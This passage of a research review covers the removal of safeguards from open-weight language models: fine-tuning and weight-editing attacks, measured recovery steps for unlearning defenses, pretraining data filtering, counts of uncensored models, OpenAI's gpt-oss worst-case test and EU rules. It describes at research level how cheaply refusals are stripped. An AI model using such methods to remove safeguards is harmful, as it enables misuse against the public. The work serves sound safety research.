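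The defenses did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps of LoRA training on data that was only 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength LoRA training, all the tuned defenses they tested left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. These methods may help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but they do little against someone trying to remove the safeguard.

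Most of the tested models are small. The few results so far on larger models suggest that they are easier to alter, though they could in principle be harder. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

### Recovery steps by method

TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become but not how much training that takes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured the recovery time of nine unlearning and resistance methods on Llama models with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model at five learning rates until it answered more than 60% of held-out WMDP biology questions correctly, and stopped after 510 steps if it had not reached that score. The table gives averages over three runs for five of the methods and for an undefended model.

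| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Fewest steps at any rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not within 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not within 510 | 30 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not within 510 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not within 510 | 66 |

The fastest attacks on the other four methods took between 23 and 43 steps. At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine methods withstood more than 500 steps, so testing only that rate would overstate their resistance. TAR looked especially strong at that rate, with accuracy still at 30.7% when the run ended, but at a higher rate it lasted 66 steps. This was the best result of the nine and several times the undefended figure, but at six questions per step it amounts to fewer than 400 training questions.

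The setup favored the attacker because Rosati, Zeng and colleagues trained the models on 1,020 other questions from the same benchmark, which teach the style of the test as well as the subject. Even the undefended model started below 60% and needed ten steps to pass that mark. Tamirisa and colleagues reported about 70% for a similar undefended model. Prompt format may explain the gap, since Qi and colleagues got scores from 50% to 73% from one model by changing the format. An attacker with only textbooks and articles might need more training, so these step counts are better for comparing methods than for predicting how long a real attack would take.

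Refusals showed the same pattern. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful questions and answers until a classifier judged more than 60% of their responses harmful. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model reached that level in 293 steps, while the models protected with RepNoise and TAR did not reach it in about 2,600. At the highest rate, the undefended model took 40 steps, the TAR model 46 and the RepNoise model 63.

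### How cheap removal is

Steps are an awkward unit because the amount of computation in each depends on the model and the amount of data. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their successful attacks on TAR took about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 800,000 times as many as the attack took.

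The impossibility proof doesn't imply anything like this ratio, because it doesn't cover the resources an attack requires. The experiments show that attackers need few resources to remove the safeguards that researchers have so far added to finished models and tested, but they can't show that every possible safeguard will fail.

A defense that survives testing can still support a claim limited to the kinds of attack tested. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it isn't understood to cover explosives. A similar rating for a model would have to list the training methods, learning rates and data it covers, and report the worst result instead of the average. It would also have to cover more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who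 run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards more easily without any training.

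## Experiments on knowledge kept out during pretraining

Refusal training and unlearning usually leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to get the model to use it. A developer can instead filter the data before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If the filter works, the model never learns the material, so an attacker has to find it and train the model on it. Filtering thus puts the limit on data into practice, although dangerous knowledge is much easier to find or work out than a secret key.

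Keeping knowledge out of a model gives little protection once an attacker has the data to teach it. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, researchers trained a small Qwen model on facts about invented authors but left out 20 of the authors, then applied the unlearning method RMU to suppress the topic further. Fine-tuning on eight facts about each missing author raised the model's score for reproducing those facts from 0.032 to 0.257. The score covers only facts in the fine-tuning data, so the attacker had to supply every fact the model was tested on.

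### Deep Ignorance

In the best-known test on language models, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on data with most of the text related to biological weapons removed.

The filter began with a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data by document count. A milder version used a trained classifier to return some harmless documents to the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

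Measuring what the models knew about biology was harder, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

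The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if the filtered models have no hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover.

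The 305 million tokens equal only about 0.06% of the tokens the models processed in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has the data.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is a rough guess, since the WMDP figure includes the cost of writing exam questions, and later attackers could copy the first attacker's dataset.

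An attacker can also get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract. This weakness matters less when the attacker needs only one paper, because anyone who can find it could also read it without the model. It would matter more for a model that can combine many papers into a working plan, which these tests didn't measure.

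Adding false information to the training data failed to strengthen the filter. The researchers had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed in the altered versions. The filtered models often scored higher on the biology questions afterwards, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards much harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

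A small classifier marked each medical token. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders was so poor at predicting medical text that an ordinary model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching the model trained on filtered documents took about 1/30 of the compute.

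The advantage was much smaller once an attacker could fine-tune. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 times as many tokens for the placeholder version as for a model treated with RMU, three times as many for the version that could read the marked tokens, and 1.5 times as many for the model trained with document filtering. They summarize the gain as up to tenfold.

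The factors of 7,000 and 13 measure different things. A model can know very little at release and still learn quickly, especially if its other training has taught it to read scientific prose.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether the documents that a filter removes could make a model harder to teach. Their method first removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. It then trains against the most clearly medical quarter of that text. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting these documents. In its simplest form, the step is

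$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + c\,\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_F),$$

where $D_F$ is the set of medical documents, $\alpha$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign means that the step raises the loss. The extra steps add about 2% to the cost of pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance as Rathi and Radford did, by fine-tuning on medical papers from the PubMed database. The table gives how many million tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

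| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER multiplied the attacker's cost by about 20 compared with document filtering alone, with little effect on the model's general ability. But the cost was still tiny. These models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the attack's share of pretraining was

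$$\frac{2.09 \times 10^6}{20 \times 1.03 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. For document filtering alone, it was about 0.0005%. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER grew about fivefold, while the number of pretraining tokens grew ninefold. The attack became more expensive in absolute terms but slightly cheaper relative to building the model.

**The filtered model apparently learned to predict how medical papers are written without getting any better at answering medical questions.** A hundred thousand tokens is only a few dozen papers, too little to teach a model much medicine, and Glarou and Jaggi's tests confirm this. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on the answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack, and 1.54 higher when it had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed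 papers.

The token counts in the table therefore understate how much fine-tuning it would take to restore medical knowledge. They may also be misleading about DETER's advantage. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens. At the end, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering. Combining DETER with token filtering might do better, but Glarou and Jaggi haven't tested this.

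The results come from one subject and one pretraining run per model. However, Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attacker's learning rate separately for each model, which makes their comparison fairer than many earlier ones.

### Filtering in models of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case closer to dangerous knowledge than medicine, which is only a stand-in for it. They trained models that learn patterns in the amino-acid sequences of proteins, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, as it did for Rathi and Radford.

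Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and cost less than $80. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that is about 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the researchers didn't have to pay for the data.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. We can't tell from either result what would happen with models hundreds of times larger.

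One finding supports withholding data. When the filter removed data on only some virus families, the model became worse mainly at those families, and what it had learned about others didn't make up for the loss. An attacker without sequences from those families would therefore have been at a real disadvantage.

### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether missing knowledge explains why the filtered models in Deep Ignorance were slow to learn. They had proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, and tested this on the released models.

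They rescaled the attention layers of the strictly filtered model by a factor of 8 without changing any of its outputs. They also rescaled the unfiltered model by a factor of 1/24 to slow its learning. Then they trained both models, with and without rescaling, on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

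| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to be faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model took longer than the original filtered one, even though it had seen all the biology documents. Slow recovery under fixed training settings is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

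I think Rosati, Carbo and colleagues go too far in concluding that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rescaling only reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 percentage points to 6. They also never tried the same rescaling on the unfiltered model. If it makes that model learn faster during fine-tuning too, an attacker would still do better with the unfiltered model.

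The attack was also very different from the one O'Brien and colleagues used. It trained the models on exam questions instead of scientific papers, used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and stopped after 293 updates instead of about 10,000. The test set had only 100 questions, which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues drew from the full benchmark, where picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Two of the four models scored below 46% on new questions, so some of the differences may reflect how well the models learned to guess.

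Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues make the more modest claim that filtering can be useful but cannot certify resistance without limits on how an attack proceeds. Their experiment supports this claim well. A fair comparison would give the attacker the best available scaling for every model and use the papers and the harder questions from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues have apparently not published a reply.

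Glarou and Jaggi did not test DETER against rescaling, so part of its twentyfold advantage could have the same cause. Tuning the learning rate doesn't rule this out, because rescaling speeds up some weights and slows down others, which no single learning rate can do. The effect might be weaker in their setup, because their attacker used Muon, an optimizer that sets the size of each update regardless of the size of the gradient. Rescaling by a factor of 8 changes the effective step sizes by a factor of 64 with plain gradient descent, but would change them by only a factor of 8 with Muon.

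### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering seems to help only with some kinds of unwanted behavior. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can produce a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes toxic text, examples of compliance with harmful requests or a very narrow scientific topic. Even for whole fields, success depends on the details of the filtering, and they cite a study in which one form was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

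O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data, and a few examples in the prompt could also bring out that behavior.

The proposed explanation is that toxicity and compliance are dispositions, which don't depend on precise facts. A model can learn to be rude from almost any large collection of text, and a handful of examples can then make it start. Laboratory knowledge consists of many separate facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a handful of examples can't replace them. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the attacks on refusals, which succeed with very little data.

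Filtering out toxic text may make a model worse at recognizing and rejecting it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out knowledge has the same effect by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

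Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes refusal easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't require understanding medicine. The filtered models were much worse at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology text from infectious disease text, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one medical subject and discuss another.

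A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but the two protect against different things. Someone who fine-tunes away the refusals of a well-filtered model gets a model that will answer but knows little about the filtered subject. When asked a medical question, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models replied that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

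## Released models and the limits set in practice

People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share the modified versions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of these modified models on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or instructions for crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

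### How many modified models people share

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 mergers with other models and 178 malicious datasets. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. The two studies searched in different ways, so their similar totals don't show that growth stopped.

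The most common way to make these models is now to edit the weights directly, without any training. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models made this way, up from about 600 in 2024. The head of an AI security company told the broadcaster that a $400 laptop is enough to make one. The impossibility proof covers such edits, but a certificate based only on the number of training steps does not.

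After a tool that automates the editing used to remove safeguards came into use in November 2025, the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on uncensored models had started to climb months earlier, when the models became easier to install. Apparently, the effort of removing safeguards had not been the limiting factor for application developers.

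Hugging Face can't withdraw a model by taking down one account or one original, even though three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, along with its models, but other people's copies remain, including some on other sites.

### What the counts leave out

These numbers show that removal is common, but they don't measure the resources each removal took or the harm that followed. They also exclude people who modify a model and keep it private, as a careful criminal probably would.

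Download counts don't show who ran a model or why, and their average is a poor guide to the typical model. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, but each of the top ten had at least 2.5 million. Those ten account for at least 14% of all the downloads.

10a Labs also looked for software that uses uncensored models and found 1,643 applications on GitHub. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

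Harm from image generators is better documented than harm from text models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that image tools hosted on Hugging Face are apparently often used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Those tools had almost no safeguards to begin with, so this second problem has little to do with tampering.

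The evidence on text models is mostly anecdotal because developers can't see how people use their copies. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the model supplied anything the person couldn't have found elsewhere. Uncensored models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks.

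### How onerous is onerous enough?

Casper and colleagues state the impossibility claim informally as "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone". This goes further than the proof in one respect, because the proof lets the adversary overwrite the weights instead of training them. The claim isn't true of every possible network, since gradient descent never changes the network with three copies and a majority vote. But it seems to summarize the experiments on language models accurately.

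They conclude that practical defenses "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". How onerous is sufficient depends on the attacker. They point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the resistance developers can build in, or the difficulty of getting training data, will create a meaningful barrier.

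A developer who expects the safeguard to fail can still usefully ask how dangerous the model would become if an attacker spent a given budget on making it as dangerous as possible.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of making the model weights public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

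They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. A million dollars is 20,000 times the estimated $50 in computing time for the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

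The refusals gave no protection against such an attacker. An extra round of training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. The case for release therefore had to be based on what the model could do without the refusals.

In symbols, let $R_B(\theta)$ be the set of weight settings that an attacker with budget $B$ can reach from the released weights $\theta$, and let $c$ measure dangerous capability. The developer wants to know whether

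$$\max_{\theta' \in R_B(\theta)} c(\theta') < c_{\text{High}},$$

where $c_{\text{High}}$ is the level that OpenAI's risk policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

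On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

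Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On harder tests in simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the gains in biology had come from ending refusals and from better web browsing. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

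OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of the versions it had made more dangerous.

As with recovery times, each fine-tuned model's score gives only a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues tried to get closer to the maximum by using OpenAI's best training methods and checking alternatives. In cybersecurity, none of the alternatives added more than four percentage points. But the researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more.

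OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss. OpenAI's o4-mini model, which did not have this cut, was about equally good at general tasks and no better at biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect. This is weak evidence about strict filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject.

The comparison with other open-weight models is also weak because the researchers didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. That error makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, which is safer than making it look smaller. But a rule that allows any release with a small added risk has the same flaw as a limit on the size of each weight change, because small increases can add up. Wallace and colleagues warn that the total risk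 could reach a dangerous level this way and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The reassurance is also temporary. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for biology, open-weight models would have reached ChatGPT agent's level by about the middle of 2026.

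Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular model families released between January and October 2025, each its developer's most downloaded. Only OpenAI reported testing what adversarial fine-tuning could do to its model. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training models to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and the UK AI Security Institute also recommends them.

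### Limits that a fine-tuning service can enforce

OpenAI had to guess an attacker's budget, but the provider of a fine-tuning service can set it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lists what anyone holding the weights controls: the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. A service can fix or limit all of these, as long as it doesn't release the weights and counts all of a customer's jobs toward the same limits.

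The provider can also test the model again after every update and may catch hidden changes like those in Bakman and colleagues' fragile models. If someone discovers a new weakness, the provider can run another test and withdraw the model.

Screening is far from reliable, though. Casper and colleagues note that several published attacks worked through fine-tuning services, and they describe detecting deliberately disguised training data as an unsolved problem. Testing the finished model avoids having to judge the data, but it can find only the kinds of misbehavior that the tests cover.

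*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) combines the two approaches. An AI agent examines the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, then rates the risk from 0 to 10. The test set contained eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Five harmless models are too few to estimate how often the agent would wrongly flag ordinary customers' models. Even if it flagged none of the five, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

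Before releasing a model openly, a developer can also offer it through a service to see what customers try to do with it while it can still be withdrawn. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this would usually not restrict the training data, because the goal is to observe realistic misuse. None of the ten developers in their survey reported releasing a model in stages.

### The European Union's one-third threshold

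The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a limit on modification, but its purpose is to determine when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models have legal duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The rough criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

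If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. For most models, a modifier who passes the threshold must document only the changes and the new data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

Removing a safeguard takes far less compute than the European Commission's criterion of a third of the model's original training compute. For Llama-3-8B, a third is about 270,000 times what one successful attack on TAR used. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage because most people who adapt models avoid the burden of a provider's duties.

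The threshold determines who is responsible for a modified model, not whether the model is safe. One reason given for it is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications, including those that remove refusals, though this isn't explicit in the guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has based its enforcement on them since its powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

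A limit on compute would give more assurance of safety if it also limited how much a model's behavior could change. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique that could use the amount of fine-tuning to bound the change in behavior, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

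They propose measuring the change directly, preferably by comparing the two models' capabilities across a broad range of tasks. That comparison could miss the removal of refusals, which can leave a model's capabilities almost intact. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to later work.
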